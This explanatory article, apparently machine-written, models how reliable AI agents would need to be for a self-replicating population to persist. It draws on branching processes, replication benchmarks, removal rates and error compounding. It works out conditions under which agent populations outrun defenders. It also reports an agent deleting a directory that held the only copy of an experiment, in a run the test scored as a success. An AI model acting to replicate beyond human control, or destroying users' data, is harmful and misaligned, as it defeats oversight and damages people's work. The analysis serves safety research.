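# How reliable AI agents would have to be for a population of them to sustain itself

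## What is a self-sustaining population of AI agents, and what counts as an attempt?

A self-sustaining population of AI agents is a group of running agents that, without human help, obtains its own resources and replaces copies at least as fast as it loses them. AI safety researchers ask whether such a population could form because switching off any single machine would not end it. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study AI systems that pay for and extend their own operation, and regard them as a near-term possibility. People disagree about how often the agents would have to get things right, and much of the disagreement comes from using the word "reliability" to mean different things.

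An agent of this kind has two parts, a large language model and a scaffold. The model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Training produces a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights and large enough computers can run the model. The scaffold is ordinary software that runs the commands the model writes, returns the results, keeps notes, and repeats the cycle until the job ends. A copy is another running agent with the same model and an equivalent scaffold, and it can do whatever the original could, including make further copies. Files that sit unused on a rented server are not yet a copy.

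### Where the question came from

In an early public test, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, evaluated whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously and gather resources. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes this preliminary evaluation, which found that the model probably could not yet do so. A footnote in the report traces the idea of self-replication back at least to the Morris worm of 1988, a program that spread by itself from computer to computer.

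The term "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) came from ARC's evaluation team, since renamed METR. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan and colleagues, 2025) dates the proposal to July 2023. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself, and adapt to new challenges outside the laboratory. Adaptation distinguishes such an agent from a computer worm, which repeats what its programmer wrote and stops spreading when that no longer works. The 2023 study was a pilot that tested four agents on twelve tasks, and the agents completed only the easiest tasks.

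Pan and colleagues treat ARA as a threat model, an account of how harm could come about. A commenter under the post *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation* recalls that ARA began mainly as a benchmark that roughly tracks other dangers and is easier to measure. The difference matters for reliability because the makers of a benchmark can choose whatever pass mark is useful to them. A claim that a population would sustain itself depends on the success rate it would actually need, which a pass mark does not establish.

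Wijk (2023) comes closer to the population question in *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a post giving his own views rather than those of ARC's team. He imagines a system in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, its own weights and scaffold, and a modest amount of money. The system meets his threshold if it can fund and create replicas that start with roughly the resources it had. To make this testable in a laboratory, he assumes that going from one copy to a few is enough to show that many are possible, and that circumstances are generally favourable. Because the threshold requires only that the system can replicate in this way, it doesn't specify how often the system must succeed.

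### What a population has to keep doing

Four activities have to continue for as long as the population lasts:

- Obtaining computing power. In Wijk's version the system earns more than it spends on its own upkeep and uses the surplus to rent more machines.
- Making working copies. The agent has to install its model and scaffold on a new machine and deal with the bugs that come up.
- Maintaining the copies. Websites close, banks tighten their checks, competitors move into a market that used to pay. Wijk counts all of these as ordinary changes that a system at his threshold would have to cope with.
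- Replacing copies that break or that someone shuts down. Qu and colleagues write the condition as $\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$: new working instances have to appear faster than outsiders take old ones away.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, drew up a slightly different list for *RepliBench*, a set of tests published in 2025. Its four capabilities are obtaining the weights, replicating onto new computers, obtaining resources, and persistence, which means holding on to those computers and staying out of human control. The extra item is obtaining the weights, which a model inside a company's data centre would have to do first to escape. A population that already has the weights need not repeat this step for every copy. METR's original framework also left it out, as Pan and colleagues point out. AISI notes that a model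 that fails the component tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but one that passes them all might still fail to combine them.

Replacement is the least familiar of the four, and a much simpler system shows it in isolation. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, simulated a fleet of file-sharing servers that pay their own rent. Every twelve hours, each server follows fixed rules, with no language model, to extend its lease, pay for a new server, pass its remaining money to a healthier one before expiring, or do nothing. With a simulated income, the fleet held between 40 and 80 live servers over 510 days, during which 268 servers started up and 190 expired. It survived these losses because any server with a surplus could start a new one. With a single lump sum of €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers and ran out of money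 on day 153. The simulation shows that a population can persist while most of its members expire, but it is weak evidence about AI agents, whose difficulty lies in doing the tasks that Dogariu and Pouwelse scripted in advance.

### Two ways to copy an agent

What an agent has to copy to replicate itself depends on where its model runs. For agents that run their own weights, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete working replica without human supervision, by copying the agent's weights, application code and runtime environment (the supporting software a program needs) to other machines. Pan and colleagues likewise require the AI system itself to end up running on the target machine.

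Other agents call a company's model over the internet and don't hold its weights. Such an agent differs from others in a few text files that contain its instructions, personality and notes, and the scaffold is often free to download. The post *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) discusses agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that became popular early in 2026, and gives the size of these files as about 50 kilobytes. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte, some twenty million times as much. In the post's harmless example, a user asks an agent to copy itself to a rented server and goes to bed. The agent then rents the server, copies the files across and starts the new instance.

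So "making a copy" can mean a very large job or a rather small one, and a success rate on the small job is little evidence about the large one. An agent copied without weights depends on a company that can refuse to serve it. If the company does refuse, every copy that relies on it stops at once unless it can switch to another model. An agent with its own weights avoids that dependence but has to find and pay for much more powerful machines.

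### Steps, attempts, lifetimes and populations

An attempt is one try at a stated goal, from start to finish. Unless stated otherwise, the goal is to set up a working new copy. The per-attempt success rate, *p*, is the probability that an attempt succeeds.

An agent's reliability can depend greatly on whether it is measured per step or per attempt. Suppose an agent needs twenty steps to set up a copy, gets the first nineteen right every time, and always fails at the last. It is 95% reliable per step and 0% reliable per attempt. Something similar happened in early tests. In OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model scored 0% on ARA tasks across 100 trials, although it completed some of the substeps. METR's researchers had seen the same with their first agents. Under the announcement of their pilot study, *ARC Evals new report* (2023), they explained that they had stopped letting humans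 fix small mistakes along the way, and that agents could then get quite close to the end of a task and fail on something tiny.

An agent that succeeds at one attempt in ten would be too unreliable for contract work. But if it makes thirty attempts before someone shuts it down, it leaves three copies on average and, if the attempts are independent, has a 96% chance of leaving at least one. The population grows only if the reproduction number, the average number of working copies each agent leaves, is above 1. Qu and colleagues describe this as a shift from the persistence of an instance to the persistence of a lineage, where any one host can be lost as long as the line continues. "90% reliable" could therefore describe a step, an attempt, an agent's whole life or the survival of the population, which are very different claims.

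Test results need the same care. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, call a single attempt a "sample" and keep it apart from the task that the agent is attempting and from the wider setting of that task. They do so because an average over many tasks hides how the success rate varies from one task to another. Two further measures describe what happens when an agent tries the same task several times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the probability that all *k* succeed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) credits the first measure to a 2021 paper by Chen; Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced the second. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed,

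$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k.$$

An agent with a *p* = 50% chance of succeeding on each attempt has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (pass@10) and a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all ten (pass^10).

Yao and colleagues wanted a second measure because pass@k suits jobs such as programming, where an automatic test can pick out the one try that worked. In customer service, an agent asked to change a flight has to get it right for each customer. In their tests of simulated customer service, GPT-4o (a leading model at the time) succeeded on about 61% of single tries at the retail tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. The formula would have given 2% if every task had been equally hard. One would expect this gap if the model solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, which is a good reason to check what went into an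 average success rate before using it in either formula.

The meaning of a published score also depends on its *k*. The GPT-4o system card reports 95% on an interview for research programmers, but as pass@100. A success rate of only 3% per attempt would be enough to reach that score if all the questions were equally hard. AISI gives its main RepliBench results as pass@10.

### Two intuitions

On one view, the agents would have to be nearly perfect. Setting up a copy is a long task, and keeping a population running for months is a far longer one, with thousands of steps that depend on one another. Qu and colleagues, who think such systems may come soon, still call reliability over long tasks a central bottleneck. Agents build on their own earlier output, so a small early error can spread through everything that follows. An agent also can't try again if it deletes its own files or spends the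 last of its money. People who hold this view will look at pass^k, or at the success rate on the longest tasks, and will take a 50% success rate as a sign that the agents are far from sustaining themselves.

On the other view, an agent can fail most of the time and still succeed often enough, because software is cheap to run. If a failed attempt takes an hour of computer time and costs little money, the agent can try again, and a thousand agents can make a thousand attempts at once. A reader made this argument in a comment on METR's 2023 announcement, writing that the researchers had tested whether their agent would "definitely do the thing" when the important question was whether any agent could "ever do the thing" within a reasonable number of tries. People who hold this view would measure reliability with pass@k, and would point out that a successful copy starts making attempts of its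 own.

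## How often can attempts fail before the population dies out?

An agent that makes *n* attempts in its life, each with success probability *p*, leaves *np* working copies on average. So the reproduction number is

$$R = np,$$

and it is above 1 whenever *p* is above 1/*n*. With ten attempts an agent needs a success rate above 10%, with a hundred it needs more than 1%, and with a thousand it needs more than 0.1%. The number of attempts depends on how fast the agent works and how long it lasts, so anything that halves its lifetime doubles the success rate it needs.

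### Why the threshold is at 1

The mathematics began with a question about surnames. In 1873 the English scientist Francis Galton asked readers of *The Educational Times* what share of surnames would disappear if men had varying numbers of sons. Henry William Watson, a clergyman, sent in a solution, and the two then wrote a paper together. Their model, the Galton–Watson branching process, applies to any population whose members reproduce independently and with the same odds. Physicists have since used it for neutrons in a chain reaction, and biologists for new genes.

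Let *q* be the probability that the line descending from one founder eventually dies out. The line dies out if the founder leaves no copies, or leaves one copy whose line dies out, or leaves two whose lines both die out, and so on. If $P_i$ is the probability of leaving exactly *i* copies, then

$$q = P_0 + P_1 q + P_2 q^2 + P_3 q^3 + \dots$$

The extinction probability is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. If the average number of copies is 1 or less, the only solution is *q* = 1 and the line is certain to die out, unless every member leaves exactly one successor. If the average is above 1, the line has some chance of lasting forever. Watson wrongly concluded that every surname must vanish, although the French statistician Irénée-Jules Bienaymé had published the correct answer in 1845.

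Exact replacement (*R* = 1) is therefore not quite enough. The population stays the same size on average, but its actual size varies at random and eventually reaches zero.

Survival can also be unlikely when *R* is only slightly above 1. In 1927 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated the chance that a new beneficial gene survives when it starts in a single individual. UBC's *Probabilistic Model*, a university lecture page, explains that he assumed offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results from many independent chances that are each small. If carriers leave 1 + *s* offspring on average and *s* is small, the gene survives with a probability of about 2*s*. With an average of 1.02 offspring, that probability is about 4%, so the gene usually disappears despite its advantage.

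An agent's line is less likely to die out if the agent is well above the threshold. For the earlier example of an agent with thirty attempts and a 10% success rate, solving the equation gives a 5% chance that its line dies out.

### When a failed attempt can end the agent

So far a failed attempt has cost the agent nothing except one of its *n* tries. Some failures are worse. The agent may break its own software, or do something that leads the owner of a machine to shut it down. Suppose each attempt ends in one of three ways: a new copy with probability *p*, the loss of the agent with probability *d*, or no change, after which the agent tries again. An agent then makes 1/*d* attempts on average before one of them ends it. Putting 1/*d* in place of *n* gives

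$$R = \frac{p}{d}.$$

The population can grow if successes are more common than fatal failures. Harmless failures drop out of the formula, however many there are.

A low-risk agent with *p* = 6% and *d* = 3% fails at 94% of its attempts, but it gets about 33 attempts and leaves two copies on average, so its population can grow. A high-risk agent with *p* = 45% and *d* = 50% is more than seven times as likely to succeed at each attempt, but it gets only two attempts and leaves 0.9 copies on average, so its population dies out.

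Ranking these two agents by success rate alone would put them in the wrong order. This mistake is easy to make with test results because testers normally start every trial in a fresh environment. An agent that wrecks its own machine on the first trial still gets a second, and the first is recorded as an ordinary failure, so the test measures *p* but not *d*.

Under the same formula, a more cautious agent can have a higher *R* even if it succeeds less often. If the high-risk agent gave up its most dangerous attempts, and this cut its success rate from 45% to 20% and its fatal failure rate from 50% to 5%, its *R* would rise from 0.9 to 4.

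Agents also disappear for reasons unrelated to their mistakes, such as when a lease runs out or someone finds and removes them. If this happens with probability *h* in the time one attempt takes, then *R* = *p*/(*d* + *h*). For the low-risk agent, an *h* of 3% brings *R* down to 1.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, derive the same kind of threshold from population ecology. In their model of agents that work alone, each agent makes one attempt per time interval. A successful attempt adds $\kappa$ agents on average, and a fraction $\mu$ of all agents disappears each interval, from all causes. The population grows if the success rate is above $\mu/\kappa$. If each success adds one copy and only fatal failures remove agents, this is the condition *p* > *d*. If each success led to five copies, the low-risk agent would break even at a success rate of only 0.6%.

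They count a controller with several subagents as one agent. Their formula, like *R* = *p*/*d*, holds only if each copy is as capable as its parent. If six in ten of the low-risk agent's copies ran but could not replicate, its effective *R* would be 0.8.

### Founders

Extinction has a simple formula here as well. Look at the next attempt that changes anything. With probability *p*/(*p* + *d*) it succeeds, and there are now two agents, whose lines both die out with probability *q*². Otherwise the agent is gone. So

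$$q = \frac{p\,q^2 + d}{p + d},$$

which has two solutions, *q* = 1 and *q* = *d*/*p*. If *p* is larger than *d*, the extinction probability is *d*/*p*. The lines of *N* founders must all die out for the population to disappear, so for *N* founders it is

$$\left(\frac{d}{p}\right)^N.$$

For the low-risk agent, this gives a 50% chance of extinction with one founder, 12.5% with three and about 0.1% with ten. Most of the danger comes early, because a population that has grown from one agent to ten is as safe as one that started with ten. For the high-risk agent, extra founders only delay extinction.

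The fate of a single line is therefore weak evidence about *R*. Half of all lines with *R* = 2 die out, so one failed outbreak would not show that the agents were below the threshold. A population below the threshold can also produce many agents before it dies out. At *R* = 0.9, a founder's line contains ten agents on average, counting the founder. A hundred founders would produce about a thousand agents, so an observer who arrived early might think the population was established.

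### Uneven success

The analysis so far assumes that every agent has the same odds, but real agents would be in different situations. Some would run on a fast machine that nobody checks, and others on a machine whose owner notices them within the hour. Epidemiologists faced the same problem with the 2003 SARS outbreak, in which a few patients infected very many others.

*Moving beyond averages* (Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and Getz, 2006) gives each infected person an individual reproductive number, the expected number of new cases that person causes, which varies around the population average. A smaller dispersion parameter, *k*, means more variation. If everyone has the same individual number, the number of cases each person causes follows a Poisson distribution. If people transmit at the same rate but stop being infectious at random, at a constant rate, it follows a geometric distribution,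 which corresponds to *k* = 1. The agents with constant *p* and *d* fit the geometric case because chance alone gives some of them much longer lives than others.

When they analysed transmission data for a range of diseases, they found that models with equal infectiousness could not account for the observed patterns. For COVID-19, *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* put *k* at around 0.1, which would mean that about 10% of cases caused 80% of the spread. Applying these three patterns to agents with an average of two copies each gives very different prospects:

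| Pattern of reproduction at *R* = 2 | Agents that leave no copy | Extinction from one founder | Extinction from ten founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal odds for all (Poisson) | 14% | 20% | about 1 in 8 million |
| Constant *p* and *d* (geometric, *k* = 1) | 33% | 50% | 0.1% |
| As uneven as COVID-19 (*k* = 0.1) | 74% | 89% | 31% |

The threshold is still 1 in every row, but unevenness raises the number of founders a population needs for a good chance of survival. With *k* = 0.1, a population would need about forty founders to reduce its extinction risk to 1%. The COVID-19 value is only an illustration, since machines and software could make the spread among agents more or less even than the spread of a virus.

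Below the threshold, variation makes the largest outbreaks larger. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* notes that large outbreaks can occur even if the reproduction number is less than 1. These outbreaks still die out, but they could do damage before then.

Variation also makes *R* harder to estimate. Epidemiologists often calculate it by multiplying contacts per day, the chance of infection per contact, and the number of days a person stays infectious. The equivalent for agents is attempts per day, times *p*, times days of life. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues point out that multiplying the averages gives the wrong answer if the factors are correlated. Suppose half the agents make 40 attempts each with a 5% success rate, and the other half make 4 attempts each with a 1% success rate. Multiplying the averages, 22 attempts and 3%, gives an *R* of 0.66,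 which suggests a dying population, but the true average is 1.02.

Multiplying averages can also overestimate *R*. Suppose half the agents make 100 attempts each, with a 1% chance of success per attempt, and the other half make 4 attempts each, with a 25% chance. Multiplying the average number of attempts (52) by the average success rate (13%) gives an *R* of nearly 7, but the true *R* is 1 because every agent leaves one copy on average.

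If copies inherit whatever made their parent successful, even the correct average is a poor guide to how fast the population will grow. In the population with a true average of 1.02, the better half have an *R* of 2. If their copies also have an *R* of 2, this group will soon make up nearly the whole population, which will then grow at the group's rate.

Some early evidence suggests that agents can pass on an advantage. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published experiments on small models and self-replication. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*, instances of one small model did better after reading notes left by earlier instances, with their success rate rising from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. A population that began slightly below the threshold could cross it this way if it lasted long enough, and testing only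 first-generation agents would miss the change.

### Speed and removal

The reproduction number has no unit of time. One population with *R* = 2 might double in a day and another in a year, and the faster one would be harder to stop. If each agent makes *a* attempts per day, the population grows at a rate of *a*(*p* − *d*) per day. For the low-risk agent, *p* − *d* is 3%, so its population doubles in about 23 days at one attempt a day and in a little over two days at ten. Quick, inexpensive attempts therefore help the population grow faster even when they leave *R* unchanged.

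To stop growth, outsiders have to remove agents as fast as the population adds them. If *T* is the doubling time, the extra removal rate they need is

$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{T}.$$

With a doubling time of five days, this comes to about 14% of the population per day, on top of the losses that the doubling time already includes. A single daily sweep would have to remove 13%. With a doubling time of a month, a little over 2% a day is enough. With a doubling time of one day, each daily sweep would have to remove half of the agents.

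Press accounts of Anthropic's study suggest that replication speed could vary widely. Digital Trends reports that the company estimated an initial doubling time of roughly a day. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that an AI worm on low-powered hardware could need days for parts of the process. It adds that the network could keep growing, though more slowly than some conventional malware, if compromised devices infected enough additional machines. Both the doubling time and the growth are projections. Anthropic demonstrated complete replication on a simplified test network with some security measures removed.

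The removal rate is a share of the population, but the people and organisations removing agents tend to have a fixed capacity. A team that can remove 100 agents a day can keep a population with a five-day doubling time from growing only while it has fewer than about 720 members. An unchecked population starting from ten agents would pass that size in about a month, and the same team would then fall further behind each day. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the share lost stays constant as the population grows, but they mention that it could rise because larger populations may be easier to detect.

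The chance of dying out also depends on whether defenders weaken every agent or remove some entirely. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues found that controls aimed at individuals are more likely to stop an outbreak than population-wide controls that reduce the average number of new infections per case by the same amount. Suppose a population of agents with constant *p* and *d* has an *R* of 4, and defenders reduce it to 2. If they halve every agent's success rate, a single founder's line dies out with probability 50%. If they instead remove half of all agents before their first attempt, the founder included, the probability is 75%. Early removal is more effective because it can end the line at the founder, and this advantage shrinks once the population is large.

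### Running out of machines

No population can double forever, because only some computers are powerful enough and open to the agents. Suppose there are *M* suitable machines, each with room for one agent, and the agents try them at random. When *N* of them are already occupied, an attempt can succeed only on the remainder, so

$$R(N) = \frac{p}{d}\left(1 - \frac{N}{M}\right).$$

With 10,000 suitable machines, the low-risk agent starts with an *R* of 2. *R* falls to 1.6 when 2,000 machines are occupied and to 1 when 5,000 are. The population then stops growing and fluctuates around that level. In general, a population settles at a share of 1 − *d*/*p* of the machines. An agent with an initial *R* of 1.1 would settle at only 9%, or about 900 machines, so agents that start with an *R* barely above 1 remain a small population even when nobody removes them.

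In principle, chance will still end such a population eventually, because its size is capped and an unlucky run of losses can always reduce it to zero. The expected time until extinction grows roughly exponentially with the number of machines. A population capped at twenty machines might not last long, while one with thousands could outlast any period that matters in practice.

This steady level depends on machines becoming available again after an agent disappears. If the owners repair each machine so that no agent can use it again, the supply only shrinks. A population that starts with *R* = 2 would then have used about 80% of the machines by the time it died out. To last, it would need a continuing supply of new machines or have to learn to use machines that earlier agents could not. Suitable machines also differ in difficulty, and if agents take the easy ones first, *p* falls sooner than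 the formula implies.

### If attempts are not independent

The formula *R* = *np* still holds under a good deal of dependence between attempts, because averages add up whether or not the events are linked, but dependence can greatly change the extinction probabilities. In the earlier example, an agent with thirty attempts and a 10% success rate had a 5% chance of its line dying out. If each agent's attempts instead all succeed or all fail together, depending on the circumstances in which it starts, one agent in ten leaves thirty copies and the other nine leave none. The average is still three copies, but a single founder's line now dies out about 90% of the time.

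The formula for founders is also inaccurate when the agents' fates are linked. Ten low-risk founders have a 0.1% risk of extinction only if their lines succeed or fail independently. If one event would end all ten lines or none, the risk is as high as for a single founder. Copies that all rely on one company's model are exposed to this kind of correlated failure. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports Anthropic's view that agents carrying their own weights would have no central switch-off point. Such agents would still share any weaknesses in the model.

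Dependence can also work in the agents' favour. Crawley and Tanaka wrote their paper mainly to study agents that cooperate, pooling their work on a joint attempt so that the success rate rises with the size of the group. A small group may then be below the threshold and a large group of identical agents above it. Ecologists know this as a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who with a colleague found in 1932 that goldfish in a group survived longer than goldfish kept alone. Crawley and Tanaka give the success rate of a group of *N* agents as

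$$p(N) = 1 - (1 - p_{\text{ref}})\left(\frac{N}{N_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-\beta},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the success rate that testers have measured in a group of size $N_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ describes how much extra agents help. In their worked example, sixteen agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires 20%, and $\beta$ is 0.035. The population shrinks if it has fewer than about 463 members and grows if it has more. A laboratory that tested sixteen agents would see a group in decline and might wrongly conclude that the model was safe in any number.

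That threshold is very uncertain. Crawley and Tanaka fitted $\beta$ to results that OpenAI had published for groups of one, four and sixteen agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069. In the worked example, the threshold is about 1,800 agents with the lowest value and about 90 with the highest. Each fit uses only three data points, from a task other than replication, and Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits only as a check that the model is consistent with the data. If communication becomes a bottleneck, the success rate may level off below 20%, and then no group would be large enough.

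Their growth equation also tracks the average population, which can be misleading when agents make joint attempts. Suppose a group loses 20% of its members and makes one joint attempt in each interval. The attempt succeeds 25% of the time, and a success adds as many new members as the group had at the start of the interval. This success rate is above the required 20%, and the average size grows by 5% per interval. But a success multiplies the group by 1.8 and a failure multiplies it by 0.8, so with three failures for every success, a typical group shrinks by about 2% per interval. A few very lucky groups account for all the growth in the average. Agents could avoid most of this risk by splitting into many separate teams, but each team would have a lower success rate.

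## How do errors add up over a long task, and what can retries repair?

An attempt to set up a copy consists of many steps, and its success rate depends on how failures at those steps combine. In the simplest case, each of *s* steps succeeds with probability *r*, independently of the others, and one failed step ruins the attempt. Then

$$p = r^s.$$

An attempt with ten steps, each 90% likely to succeed, has a 35% chance of success. At 99% per step, an attempt with a hundred steps has a 37% chance, and one with a thousand steps has about one chance in 23,000.

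Success rates multiply across the steps of a task, which is the main reason to think the agents must be nearly perfect. Inexpensive retries make up for this only while the task is short. An agent that succeeds 35% of the time needs about three attempts to replace itself, but one that must complete a thousand steps at 99% each needs about 23,000. At that rate, every 69 extra steps double the number of attempts.

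The same arithmetic helps agents whose steps are already reliable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how many steps an agent can chain together before its chance of overall success falls to *a*:

$$H_a = \frac{\ln a}{\ln r}.$$

For *a* = 50%, this comes to 69 steps at 99% reliability per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement that is barely noticeable when testing single steps therefore makes the agent's longest feasible task about ten times longer.

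### The half-life model

Steps are hard to count in real work, so METR measures tasks by how long a skilled human needs for them. An agent's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford looked for a simple rule behind METR's results. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he found that they roughly fit a constant hazard rate, which means that an agent still on track has the same chance of going wrong in each further minute of human working time. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and an agent's 50% horizon, $T_{50}$, is then its half-life. On a task of length *t*, it succeeds with probability

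$$2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

and its horizons at two success rates *a* and *b* are related by

$$\frac{T_a}{T_b} = \frac{\ln a}{\ln b}.$$

An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of about three hours and a 99% horizon of under nine minutes. On a task that takes a human forty hours, it would succeed 6% of the time.

Ord took the fit to a constant hazard as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. Humans did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies 6% success at twelve hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that humans might be better at correcting earlier failures, although mixing people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

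The model fits only approximately. It predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

### Does the hazard stay constant?

Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where he accepted a new analysis of METR's data. The analysis used a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter to the half-life model. A shape of 1 means the hazard is constant, and a lower value means it falls as the task goes on. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for humans was 0.37.

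This change greatly affects how many attempts an agent needs. The table compares the two models for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Human time for the task | Success, constant hazard | Success, Weibull shape 0.6 | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% | 1.1 or 1.2 |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% | 16 or 5 |
| 100 hours | 0.1% | 6% | about 1,000 or 16 |

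If an agent's risk of failing at each step falls as a task goes on, it is less reliable on short tasks than an agent with a constant risk, but much more likely to finish a very long task occasionally. That would support the view that many cheap attempts are enough.

However, an average over many tasks can show a falling hazard even if the hazard is constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of two hours on difficult kinds of work and twenty hours on easier kinds. Among tasks that take a human twenty hours, nearly all the successes come from the easier kinds, so the average success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer than that. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual curves can't rule out even a hazard that rises during the task, however precisely researchers measure them.

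Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes as an agent works. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a comparable two-hour task. If the hazard falls, two successes are less likely, because both runs have to get through the early part, where the hazard is highest. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five leading models in the older of two data releases, the results pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test assumes that runs are independent and that difficulty doesn't vary systematically with length. Even clear evidence of a rising hazard could mean that longer tasks get harder faster for agents than for humans, rather than that agents get worse as they work.

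Experiments with adjustable task lengths partly support the simple model. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 runs and compared three shapes of decline. Geometric decay, the pattern that a constant failure rate per step produces, fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success stayed high up to a critical length and then collapsed.

An average success rate across tasks may not show whether a population of agents can sustain itself, because the agents have to repeat one particular task, making copies of themselves. If they never succeed at that task, retrying won't help. In METR's data, and apparently in the customer-service tests described earlier, there are many tasks at which a given agent either always succeeds or always fails. Zhao cites an analysis in which the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared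 with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

### Repeating a step instead of the whole attempt

So far a failed step has meant starting again, but an agent that saves its progress can repeat only the step that failed. If each of ten steps succeeds 70% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 2.8% of the time without retries. With up to three tries at each step, each step succeeds 97.3% of the time and the whole chain 76% of the time. An agent that can only repeat the whole chain needs about 50 attempts for the same chance of success. If it discovers a failure only at the end of each attempt, it carries out about 270 steps on average before it succeeds or gives up, compared with about 12 for the agent that saves its progress.

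The saving depends on noticing that a step has failed. If the agent misses a failure, it carries on from a faulty state and the attempt is ruined. For the same ten steps at 70%, the success rate is:

| Failed steps the agent notices | Up to three tries per step | Unlimited tries per step |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76% | 100% |
| 90% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 14% | 14% |
| None | 2.8% | 2.8% |

An agent that notices only half its failures gains almost nothing from a fourth or fifth try.

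Real agents often miss their mistakes. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. After a first mistake, the agent still completed the task in 30.5% of runs and never noticed the error in 38.5%. Multiplying the success rates of the steps assumes that agents never recover, so it is too pessimistic. A 30.5% recovery rate would raise the success rate of the ten-step chain, with 90% success per step, from 35% to about 55%.

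Recovery depended on the task and the environment's feedback. Software-engineering agents rarely noticed their own mistakes but often recovered, because failed tests and error messages exposed the problem. Computer-use agents noticed more of their mistakes but lacked such feedback and remained stuck. Setting up a copy has a fairly clear final check, which is whether the new agent runs and responds. The earlier steps may give much poorer feedback, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that without feedback that distinguishes correct from incorrect results, repeated revision can reinforce a mistaken diagnosis.

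To recover by retrying, the agent must also be able to undo the failure. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks, but the test scored the run as a success.

Irreversible failures reduce the benefit of retries but do not necessarily cancel it. Suppose the agent notices every failure in the ten-step task, but one in ten failures destroys it. Without retries, an attempt succeeds 2.8% of the time and destroys the agent 9.7% of the time, so *R* = *p*/*d* is only 0.29. Allowing up to three tries per step gives the agent more chances to fail fatally, and the fatal failure rate rises to 31%. But the success rate rises to 54%, which gives an *R* of 1.7. Saving progress therefore makes a shrinking population grow, although the agent is no better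 at any single step.

### Checking an answer and voting on it

If an agent can't tell whether a result is right, it can produce several and choose the most common, but this is much weaker than checking. If a step succeeds 40% of the time, three tries with a perfect checker succeed 78% of the time, because one correct result is enough. A majority vote among three tries succeeds only 35% of the time if all the wrong results agree, which is worse than a single try. With 101 votes, it succeeds about 2% of the time. If each try succeeds 60% of the time, three votes give 65% and 101 votes give 98%. Voting helps when the right answer is already the most likely one. If the wrong answers differ from one another, the right one can win with less than half the votes.

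Most real checkers fall between a perfect one and a vote. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run, and the best model found it in fewer than a third of cases. They then trained a small model for the job. Using it to select the best of several runs raised task success from 81.8% to 90.2% on a test of computer use and from 75.6% to 78.0% on a test of programming.

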